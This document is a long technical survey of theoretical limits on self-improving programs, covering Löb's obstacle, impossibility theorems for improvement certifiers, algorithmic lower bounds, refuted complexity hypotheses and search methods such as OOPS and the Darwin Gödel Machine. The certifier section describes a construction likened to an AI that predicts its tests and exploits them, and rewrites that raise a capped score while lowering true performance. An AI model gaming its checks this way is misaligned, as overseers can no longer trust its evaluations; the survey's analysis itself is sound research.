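One remedy is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let A₁ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system add the axiom that whatever the previous system proves about safety is true. A machine that uses A₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses A₉₉, and so on down to A₁. But the sequence ends after 99 successors, and each successor can prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to be improvements.

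*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead adds a notion of what a system may assert, which is weaker than truth. It also proposes that the successor should only think, while the original machine still decides what to do. In a self-rewriting machine, this could mean that some of the code can't be rewritten. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and offers two weaker logics that avoid it.

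A different approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take some steps towards showing this in *Understanding Trust*. They consider an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once, in a world where results depend only on how it behaves. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equivalent plan without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent has already worked out everything it will do, so it never needs to trust a later version of itself to think.

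For an agent that decides one action at a time, Demski and colleagues also assume that its separate decisions already fit together well. They concede that the agent's trust in itself then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They describe their theorems as sketches and say that such results are far from giving practical advice. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes it as plausible that a system using revisable estimates instead of proofs could trust itself, but does not prove this. The obstacle therefore remains for machines that require proof, and no satisfactory theorem shows that other machines can overcome it.

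### No certifier is both sound and complete

The Löbian obstacle concerns certifiers that use proofs. Moser and colleagues prove that no certifier that always finishes, whatever method it uses, accepts every improvement and rejects everything else. In their theorem, a program scores 1 if it halts with output 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program q is an improvement on p if q has the higher score.

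To prove this, suppose there is such a certifier, V, and let p be a program that always outputs 0. We can write a program q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and V has accepted a non-improvement. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has rejected an improvement. V is wrong in both cases, so no such certifier can exist.

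The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem, since for a fixed p, being an improvement on p is a property of what q computes. Their proof also constructs a program q that the certifier gets wrong, which they see as a formal version of an AI that learns to predict its tests and exploits them. Because the score ignores running time, the theorem does not directly cover a rewrite that produces the same outputs faster.

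Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, derive a similar result from Rice's theorem. They show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it reaches a fixed performance threshold. They combine this with a proof that a suitably designed self-modifying program can eventually turn itself into any other program. In that proof, the program works through every possible text in order, so the proof gives no reason to expect a good program in a reasonable time.

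Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can correctly determine, for every AI agent, whether it has general intelligence, even if general intelligence has an exact definition. Majumdar concludes that plans for self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying its own generality or its successor's. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem rules out a certifier that is right about every agent, while a self-improving system needs to be right only about the successors it adopts. The result also depends on having infinitely many tasks. If there were finitely many, each with a time limit and an exactly computable score, running the agent on all of them would show whether it has general intelligence.

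### Search, chance and secrecy

Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher that always finishes can return an improvement from every source of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the source's program. With such a searcher, a system might not have needed to judge every proposal.

In the proof, the source supplies a program q first and then only copies of the present program p, which outputs 0. When q runs, it computes what the searcher returns for this source, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. So if the searcher returns q, q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the searcher returns a copy of p or nothing at all, q outputs 1 and is an improvement that the searcher failed to return.

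Random choices do not help either. Suppose a certifier tosses coins, always finishes, and gives the right answer about each proposal with a probability of at least two thirds. An ordinary program can go through every possible sequence of tosses, compute the exact probability that the certifier accepts, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete certifier, which is impossible.

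Keeping the certifier's code secret makes it harder to write a program that exploits it, but the certifier still gets some program wrong. The theorems do not cover a certifier that consults a person, since a person's judgement is not part of the program. That leaves open whether people would judge rewrites any better.

### What limits on time and candidates restore

The guarantees hold again if we limit what the certifier has to judge. Moser and colleagues replace the original score with a capped score, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of candidates and the time allowed to generate each one. A searcher can then run every candidate for T steps and return the first that beats the current program. Any program it returns has a higher capped score than the current one, and it always finds an improvement if the candidates include one and the source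 generates them all in time. Running a million candidates for a billion steps each takes about twelve days on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

The trick with q no longer works because q would have to run the whole searcher inside itself. The searcher runs candidates for up to T steps each, so q could not finish within T steps and would get a capped score of 0. The caps can grow with the size of the problem, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance.

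But a higher capped score does not guarantee better performance. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every rewrite raises the capped score and lowers the true one. The table shows their construction for six tasks. A "slow" answer is one that arrives after the cap.

| Program | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Capped score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
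| After rewrite 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After rewrite 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After rewrite 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three rewrites makes one slow answer fast but gets another task wrong. The certifier approves all three, and it is right about the capped score each time. No program in the series tries to deceive it. The loss is real only if slow answers have some value, because the capped score is the true one for a user who would never wait longer than the cap. For users who would wait longer, Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing the program with a larger cap, which would reveal that the slow right answers have disappeared.

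### What it means when a certifier stops approving rewrites

A sound but incomplete certifier can still approve a long series of improvements. In the artificial task behind the regular-expression result, for example, every program has an alternative that is much faster on infinitely many inputs. If a formal system proves that the original program is correct, it can also prove that the alternative is correct. A certifier that counts such speedups as improvements could therefore keep approving them forever.

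An end to approvals means different things for different kinds of certifier. With the capped score and a fixed list of candidates, it means that no program on the list has a higher capped score than the current one. A search through proofs can never establish this. Its approvals may have stopped because no improvement is left, because the axioms cannot prove that a remaining rewrite is an improvement, or because the search has not yet reached the proof.

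Moser and colleagues show that every certifier based on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements under their score. Suppose program q outputs 1, and program p runs another program r and outputs 1 if r halts. Then q is an improvement on p exactly when r never halts, and no sound proof system can prove this for every r that runs forever. If a system missed only finitely many improvements, we could add them all as axioms and get a sound system that misses none, which is impossible.

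Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine with consistent axioms cannot prove from them that it will never find another target theorem. If the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove every statement, and the machine's search would eventually find another target theorem. A proof that the machine will never find one would therefore prove that its axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency. The machine can still prove for some tasks, such as addition, that no faster program exists, but that proof has to come from analyzing the task, not from a long search that finds no rewrite.

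## When an algorithm can be proved the best

To prove that no faster program exists, we have to rule out every program, including those nobody has thought of. Theorists call such a proof a lower bound, because it shows that every algorithm for the task needs at least a certain amount of time or memory. If a program takes no more than that amount, it is optimal and the search can stop. The lower bound for addition is obvious, since a program has to read all the digits, while the one for sorting takes a short argument.

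### Sorting by comparisons

Suppose a program has to put n different items in order, and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items can arrive in n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 different orders, and each needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of results. If two starting orders produced the same sequence, the program would rearrange both in the same way and get at least one wrong. Therefore 2ᵏ must be at least n!, so the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

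Five items have 120 possible orders. Six comparisons can separate only 64 of them, so every method needs at least seven. A method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 needs no more than that:

1. Compare a with b, and c with d, then compare the larger items of the two pairs. If b and d are the larger ones and d beats b, we know after three comparisons that a < b < d and c < d.
2. Insert e into the sequence a, b, d by comparing it with b and then with either a or d. That makes five comparisons.
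3. Insert c. Since c is smaller than d, it can only belong somewhere among a, b and possibly e. Comparing it first with the middle one of these settles its place in two more comparisons.

The bound is not always attainable. For twelve items it gives 29 comparisons, but Mark Wells showed by an exhaustive computer search in 1965 that the true minimum is 30. The gap hardly matters on long lists. Merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, needs at most 18.95 million comparisons for a million items. The lower bound is 18.49 million, so no other comparison-based method can reduce the worst case by more than 2.5%.

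The bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how many students got each mark and write the marks out in order, without comparing any two marks. The bound also covers only the worst case, and a program needs just n − 1 comparisons to confirm that a list is already in order. The number of comparisons doesn't determine the running time either, since two programs that make the same number can differ several times over in how well they use a processor's memory.

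A method that is optimal when we count some operations can be beaten when we count others. *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes the task of dividing a cake among n people with different tastes so that each values their own piece at 1/n of the cake or more. A method can ask people how much they value a piece, or where they would cut to get a piece of a given value. Even and Paz found a method that needs about n log n questions, and Edmonds and Pruhs proved that no method needs fewer, up to a constant factor. But in 2026 Arndt and colleagues found one that makes only about n cuts, though it needs about n² questions about value. The new method is better if we count only the cuts.

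### Tasks with a built-in minimum

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, gives lower bounds that hold whatever operations a program uses. Its proof constructs a task in which each input is the text of a program p followed by any amount of padding, with a total length of n. The right answer is "no" if p, when run on the whole input, stops within n³ steps and outputs "yes". Otherwise the right answer is "yes".

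Suppose a program q did this task and always finished within n³ steps on inputs of length n. Given its own text and some padding, q would have to output the opposite of what it outputs, which is impossible. The padding can have any length, so for every n greater than the length of its own text, q must take more than n³ steps on at least one input of length n.

A carefully written program that follows the definition takes about n³ log n steps. The extra log n factor comes from simulating p and counting its steps. So in the worst case, this program is within a factor of about log n of the best possible. Replacing n³ with other limits gives tasks with other minimum running times.

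Like the artificial task behind the regular-expression result, this task has an endless series of improvements, each much faster than the last on infinitely many inputs. But none of them reduces the worst case on long inputs below n³ steps. Whether such a program can still improve depends on whether we measure its worst case or its time on each input separately.

The time hierarchy theorem implies a minimum running time for some natural tasks. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to translate any task solvable in exponential time into chess positions on an n-by-n board. If a program could evaluate all such positions in polynomial time, all those tasks could be solved in polynomial time too. That would contradict the theorem, so no such program exists. The result does not limit how well a program can play ordinary chess, which has finitely many positions.

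### An optimal algorithm built from tiny pieces

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects a group of towns, given a list of possible links and their prices. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that finds one and proved that its running time is optimal up to a constant factor, although nobody knew what that running time was.

The proof relies on decision trees. A decision tree is a plan that specifies which two prices to compare first and, after each result, which two to compare next. Any algorithm that learns about the prices only by comparing them follows such a plan, so it needs at least as many comparisons as the best plan. For a very small network, a computer can find the best plan by trying every plan.

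Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm divides the network into pieces of about log log log n towns, which is only two or three towns when n is a billion. At that size, an exhaustive search for the best plans takes less time than reading a large network. The algorithm uses these plans to solve each piece, then merges the towns it has connected. This leaves so few towns in proportion to the links that an older method can connect them in time proportional to m. Another round on a smaller network corrects for some links that the first round treated inaccurately.

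The total time is proportional to the number of comparisons in the best plan for the whole network, whatever that number is. This time is at least proportional to m. An algorithm that Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 gives an upper bound proportional to m·α, where α grows without limit but stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. The exact growth rate was still unknown in 2024, though this makes little practical difference.

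Universal search is also optimal here, because whether a set of links is the cheapest can be checked quickly, but it has the usual enormous constant. Pettie and Ramachandran avoid that constant by searching exhaustively only within tiny pieces. Their theorem covers algorithms that compare prices and make no random choices. A 1995 algorithm by David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan uses random choices and takes time proportional to m on average.

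### Why most lower bounds are missing

The sorting proof is short because each comparison gives so little information. A general program can do anything with its input, so it is hard to prove anything useful about all the things it might do. The blog Computational Complexity gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Proving that none exists would require showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with every possible setting of its weights.

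Proving that an algorithm is the best means ruling out every better program. Proofs of this kind are possible in other fields. Mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, which meant showing that no possible arrangement is denser. But they could use the geometry of sphere arrangements, and theorists have found little comparable structure in the set of all programs.

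A typical failed proof makes an unwarranted assumption about how every possible algorithm works. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, find this flaw in a published argument that solving logical formulas takes close to 2ⁿ steps.

Restricting the operations makes proofs easier, though still hard. The permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. According to Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both Anthropic and OpenAI proved on November 23, 2026 that no method that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of operations. Theorists had considered this problem a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

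Even so, the new bound is far below the running time of any known method. Anthropic's version grows like 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3). With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, that is about three million operations for a table with 1,000 rows, while the best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The proof therefore shows that the task is hard, but it leaves open almost all of the possible improvement.

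### Lower bounds that rest on assumptions

When theorists cannot prove that a task B is hard, they often prove that it is hard if another task, A, is. They translate each input of A into an input of B, so that any fast program for B would also give a fast program for A. The result is called a conditional lower bound, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that A has no fast program.

One example is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The standard method for computing it takes about n² steps for texts of length n. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no program can lower the exponent below 2 unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2016) admitted that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions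 like this one, but defended using them because computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

Two kinds of evidence supported these assumptions. Many people had tried and failed to find faster programs, and many tasks were linked so that a faster program for one would give faster programs for the others. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reproduces a note from about two years earlier on 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious improvement on trying every triple takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. According to the note, 15 to 20 tasks are equivalent to 3SUM, so lowering the exponent for one would lower it for all. The note includes the caveat that neither kind of evidence is mathematical proof.

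### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

The best-known assumption of this sort is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It says that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has up to three parts of the form "x is true" or "x is false", and it holds if at least one of them does.

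In k-SAT, each condition has up to k parts. The strong hypothesis was that as k grows, no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. It implies the ordinary hypothesis, so refuting the ordinary one also refutes the strong one.

Progress before October 2026 was consistent with the hypothesis. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* lists the August record as about 1.307ⁿ steps, by a method that makes random choices. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every combination. But 1.307ⁿ is 2^(0.386n), so the exponent was still proportional to n. Researchers had been reducing the factor in front of n, and the hypothesis was that it could never reach zero.

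In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. It works for k-SAT with any fixed k, not just 3-SAT. Anthropic's algorithm also makes no random choices. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on October 16 with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or short pieces of text.

Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, point out that the main risk with such a check is mistranslating the theorem into Lean, so that the computer verifies a different one. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the theorem and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker running time that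 still refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and that OpenAI planned to study its proof with three specialists, including Impagliazzo and Paturi.

Szeider also calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm saves time. The best version in OpenAI's paper tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2 to the power of ten billion variables. The algorithm therefore saves no time on any input that fits in a computer's memory, although the expression for its running time suggests a tiny advantage at realistic sizes.

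The damage was much greater for theorists, because they had derived many lower bounds from the two hypotheses. The table lists some of the results that lost their support.

| Task | Standard method | What the hypotheses implied |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest group of mutual friends among n people | Exponential in n | Every method takes exponential time |
| Find a group of k mutual friends among n people | Try all groups, about nᵏ steps | The exponent must grow in proportion to k |
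| Among n lists of zeros and ones, find two that never have a 1 in the same place | Compare all pairs, about n² steps | No exponent below 2 |
| Edit distance between texts of length n | About n² steps | No exponent below 2 |

Each of these lower bounds may still be true for some other reason, because refuting the assumption behind a conditional proof does not refute its conclusion. But if a self-improving system had stopped looking for a better edit-distance program in September 2026 because of the 2015 proof, it would have lost its reason for stopping a month later. It would have been left without a better program to switch to or a proof that none existed.

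OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm did not speed up other hard tasks. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT does not help, because the translation needs many more variables than there are cities. If n cities became n² variables, for example, an exponent slightly smaller than n² would still be far larger than n. Computational Complexity notes that a similar speedup for all NP problems would need a much faster 3-SAT algorithm than OpenAI's.

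Two more assumptions failed in the same month. Theorists had believed that the lowest possible exponents were 2 for 3SUM and 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points. Anthropic found algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. If we ignore constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers.

Fortnow and Gasarch suggest replacing the old assumptions with weaker ones, such as that no algorithm for 3SUM has an exponent below 1.5, "at least until AI gives" one. This is a reasonable way to keep the theory going, but I would not rely much on the new numbers, because the evidence for them is the same kind that supported the old ones. In October, OpenAI proved a fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, from which theorists had derived limits on how well fast programs can approximate the answers to many optimisation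 problems. Those limits now depend only on P not being equal to NP.

### A limit on a method is not a limit on the task

In November 2026 OpenAI released two results about linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best values for a set of quantities subject to linear constraints, for example finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. The constraints define a many-sided solid. If the solid has corners and a best solution exists, at least one corner is a best solution. The traditional simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches such a corner.

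The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that any two corners of a solid are connected by a short walk along its edges, where the number of edges in the walk is polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI disproved this by constructing solids in which even the shortest walk between some corners is too long. Therefore, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the traditional simplex method run in polynomial time on every input, and a self-improving system that rewrote only this rule would have a provable limit.

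But the limit on walks does not apply to every method of linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, from 1979, ran in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations it needed grew with the number of digits in the input. OpenAI's other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on the number of quantities and constraints. The limit would not apply to a program that could replace the simplex method altogether.

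In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts doubts that the negative result matters much in practice, because the smallest solid in OpenAI's construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions and real simplex programs do not move between exact corners. Many of them shift the constraints slightly first, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that these versions of the method run in polynomial time. The disproof therefore shows that shifting the constraints, which programmers had adopted as a practical trick, provably makes the method faster.

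A strongly polynomial algorithm is not necessarily optimal. Any linear programming algorithm needs at least enough time to read its input, but nobody has proved a lower bound close to the new algorithm's running time.

### Old algorithms that only look optimal

Decades without improvement don't prove that an algorithm is optimal. In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all since the first algorithm in the family. Some of these, such as comparison sorting, have a matching lower bound. For others, the lack of progress may mean only that nobody has found a better algorithm yet.

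A neat formula is not good evidence that an algorithm is optimal either. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that two n-digit numbers can be multiplied in about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that does this. According to Computational Complexity, the formula looked neat enough to be optimal, but in October 2026 OpenAI found an algorithm that takes n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2⁻⁸². Others soon raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴. At that value the saving on numbers a billion digits long, ignoring constant factors, is about 0.02%, so someone who wrongly believed the old method was optimal would have lost almost nothing.

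### Why intelligence has no lower bound

Every proof in this section assumes a fixed task and a fixed measure of the resources an algorithm uses, but the word "intelligence" specifies neither. Different choices of task and measure would give different theorems, and a system that is optimal under one choice could be poor under another.

Legg and Hutter proposed an exact definition in 2007. They score an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of its Kolmogorov complexity. An agent with the highest possible score exists mathematically, but no program can compute its actions. The scores can't be computed exactly either, because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. The ranking also depends on which universal machine is used to measure complexity. If an environment's complexity differs by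 50,000 bits between two machines, its weight differs by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is enough to reverse the order of two agents.

Parts of an AI system do have fixed tasks, and some of those tasks have lower bounds. Neural networks spend much of their computation multiplying matrices, and OpenAI has proved the best possible exponent for arithmetic methods of doing this. A system that reached that bound could still become much faster by finding a way to get the same answers with fewer matrix multiplications.

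## Whether the search for improvements must be blind

When no lower bound shows that a program is the best, a self-improving system has to choose which rewrite to try next, and according to one argument, it can only guess. Blum proved that, for some tasks, no algorithm can turn every program into a much faster one, and Moser and colleagues proved that no certifier can recognise every improvement. A system that cannot compute its next improvement must therefore try rewrites until one works. Nearly all random changes break a program, and the number of possible changes doubles with every extra bit. Finding a rewrite that takes 100 bits to specify would take around 10³⁰ trials, so self-improvement would stall once the system had exhausted the shortest rewrites.

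The theorems are correct, but they do not imply that the search for improvements must be blind. They rule out a method that works on every program, but not one that works on 99% of the programs a company runs. They also apply to trial and error, which is itself a procedure. On Blum's tasks, a system that tries random rewrites may stumble on a faster program, but it has no general way to tell that program from incorrect ones. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect blind search to match or outperform reasoning.

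There is also direct evidence that the search need not be blind. The Claude model that found a faster 3-SAT algorithm wrote 14 million tokens in the process. Even if every token had been a complete guess at a program, that many blind guesses would be expected to find a program only about 24 bits, or three characters, long.

A system can also use proofs to narrow its search. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav simulated a self-improving AI that searches every program in a region around its own, but conceded that a real AI could rule out large regions by proof. For example, the lower bound for sorting means that nobody has to test a program that makes fewer comparisons than the bound allows.

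### The no-free-lunch theorems

Another argument that the search must be blind relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They considered a finite set of candidates and every possible way of scoring them. Averaged over all these scorings, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well.

Suppose there are four candidate rewrites, A, B, C and D, and each either works or fails. That makes 16 possible problems. A system tests A and finds that it fails. In the eight problems where A fails, B works in four and fails in four, and the same is true of C and D. So the system has learned nothing from the first test about which one to test next.

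This result depends on giving all 16 problems equal weight. If A and B are similar rewrites that always work or fail together, and so are C and D, only four of the 16 problems remain possible. A system that tests A and then C will then find a working rewrite within two tests if there is one, while a system that tests A and then B may need three.

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber objects that weighting all problems equally is unnatural and makes no sense for an infinite set of problems. Real tasks tend to resemble earlier ones, especially when a teacher chooses them or when each task is to improve on the last solution.

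A count of the possible problems supports this objection. A table that records whether each 100-bit program passes some test has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ such tables. Test programs that fit in a one-megabyte file can produce fewer than 2 to the power of 8,000,001 of these tables. Almost every problem in the average therefore needs a test program too long for any programmer to write.

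The theorems do imply that any method better than guessing on some problems must be worse on others, so a system can gain an advantage only from assumptions that fit its tasks.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

Search methods differ in how much they use earlier results and other knowledge. A blind search chooses each candidate without regard to how the earlier ones performed. A cumulative search keeps the best program so far and makes random changes to it. A guided search also uses knowledge or earlier results to choose the changes.

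Chaitin compared these methods in a mathematical model of evolution, which he called metabiology. Each organism is a program that takes no input and outputs a whole number, and a larger number means a fitter organism. A mutation is also a program that reads the organism's text and outputs a new organism. Each k-bit mutation has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so short ones are common, but even a short mutation can rewrite the whole organism. The new organism replaces the old one only if it outputs a larger number.

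The goal is to output a number close to the largest that any program of up to N bits can output. This never becomes easy, because that largest number grows faster than any computable function of N. The table gives the number of mutations each method has to try.

| Method | Mutations tried | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind: a new random program each time | About 2ᴺ | About 10³⁰¹ |
| Cumulative: random changes to the best program so far | Between N² and N³ | Between a million and a billion |
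| Directed: the right mutations in the right order | About N | About 1,000 |

The proof uses the probability that a program written by tossing coins will halt, which Chaitin calls Ω. Suppose the current organism outputs n. If we run all programs for n steps and add 2⁻ˡ for each l-bit program that has halted, the total is a little less than Ω. Mutation number k makes an organism that keeps running all the programs until this total has risen by 2⁻ᵏ, and then outputs the number of steps it took. If the total can rise that far, the new organism outputs a number larger than n. Otherwise it runs forever, and the model discards it.

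A directed search tries mutations 1 to N once each, in order, which brings the total to within 2⁻ᴺ of Ω. After that, no program of up to N bits that is still running will ever halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ᴺ to the total. The organism's output is then at least as large as the running time of every halting program of up to N bits, as the goal requires. A cumulative search has to wait for the same mutations to occur by chance. Mutation k occurs about once in every k trials, or somewhat less often, because writing the number k takes little more than log₂ k bits. Waiting for all N mutations in order therefore takes somewhat more than N² trials.

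No computer could run this model, because it relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program halts. The model uses the oracle to discard organisms and mutations that would run forever. Each answer can supply a bit of information that the organism could not have computed, so about N answers are enough to produce an organism with a complexity of about N bits. A closed system, which receives no outside information, gains only about 30 bits in a million generations.

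Cumulative search also needs a test that rewards small steps. If the task is to guess a 1,000-bit password and each guess is either right or wrong, there is no partial success to keep, and cumulative search takes about as long as blind search.

### Learning from earlier tasks

Universal search is blind because it gives each program a share of time that depends only on its length. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) changes these shares as it learns. It works through a series of tasks and stores the program that solves each one. It then spends half its time on extensions of its latest successful program and half on new programs. Any of these can call, copy or edit the stored programs. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that might be added to it next, so its beginning can redirect the search for the rest.

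Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 discs, but a short program that calls itself can generate the moves for any n.

When given only the puzzle, OOPS did not get beyond three discs in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier series of tasks, writing n ones followed by n twos. In about a third of a day, OOPS found a program that does this for every n, and that program also calls itself. Within another three days, OOPS found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

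The puzzle program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the stored program for ones and twos, and the other seven solve the puzzle. With this boost, the ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the last seven instructions alone, so the longer program was about 2,000 times easier to find. Schmidhuber estimates that finding the seven-instruction program would have taken several years.

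Schmidhuber provided much of the guidance. He chose the easier practice tasks, supplied instructions for moving a disc and swapping the roles of the pegs, and raised the initial probabilities of some useful instructions. OOPS does not invent its own practice tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer to solve than the final task alone.

OOPS also partly answers when to stop searching. According to Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, OOPS can typically never know that it has found the best program for all tasks in an endless series. But once it has found such a program, it wastes at most half of its later running time looking for alternatives.

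The search time still grows exponentially with the number of bits that experience does not supply. Schmidhuber calculates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits of physics, might need about a minute to find 200 new bits of a program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. Finding 300 new bits would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long.

### How much time information can save

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, derive a formula for this effect. They consider tasks with a reliable check, where a solver will find an answer sooner or later and learning can only save time. Let h be a series of T(h) steps that leads to a solution, and suppose the solver gives h a probability of 2^(−ℓ(h)). A search that divides its time according to these probabilities takes about 2^ℓ(h)·T(h) steps to find the solution. If experience D reduces ℓ(h) to ℓ(h|D), then

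time before ÷ time after = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)).

Each bit of useful information therefore halves the search time. In the Hanoi experiment, the two probabilities correspond to lengths of about 44 and 33 bits, so the earlier tasks supplied about 11 bits. The formula also applies to language models, because they give a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training raises the probabilities of steps that have been useful before. A short hint in a model's instructions could shorten the search in a similar way.

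Achille and Soatto also find a limit on how much experience can save. If the same process generates the past tasks and the new one independently, the past tasks can help only by providing information about that process. The saving in bits is therefore at most the process's Kolmogorov complexity, so if the process is simple, more data eventually stops helping.

One argument is that human writing has no such low limit, because the information that one half of a long text gives about the other half keeps growing, roughly as the length to the power of 0.8. This pattern has been measured but not proved, and it might not continue in longer texts. Kolmogorov complexity also does not account for the time needed to extract information, so a real model could save much less than the limit allows.

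### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The language model stays the same, and the agent rewrites the program around it. Each new agent is the result of four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
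2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's tests and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks, up to 200 for the most promising agents.

The rule for picking parents gives weaker agents a real chance of being chosen. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks and has no offspring is slightly more likely to be picked than one that solves 50% and has four.

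The main benchmark was SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software projects. After about two weeks and 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. Its changes included a tool for replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed, on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The original agent scored 14.0% on Polyglot.

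| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
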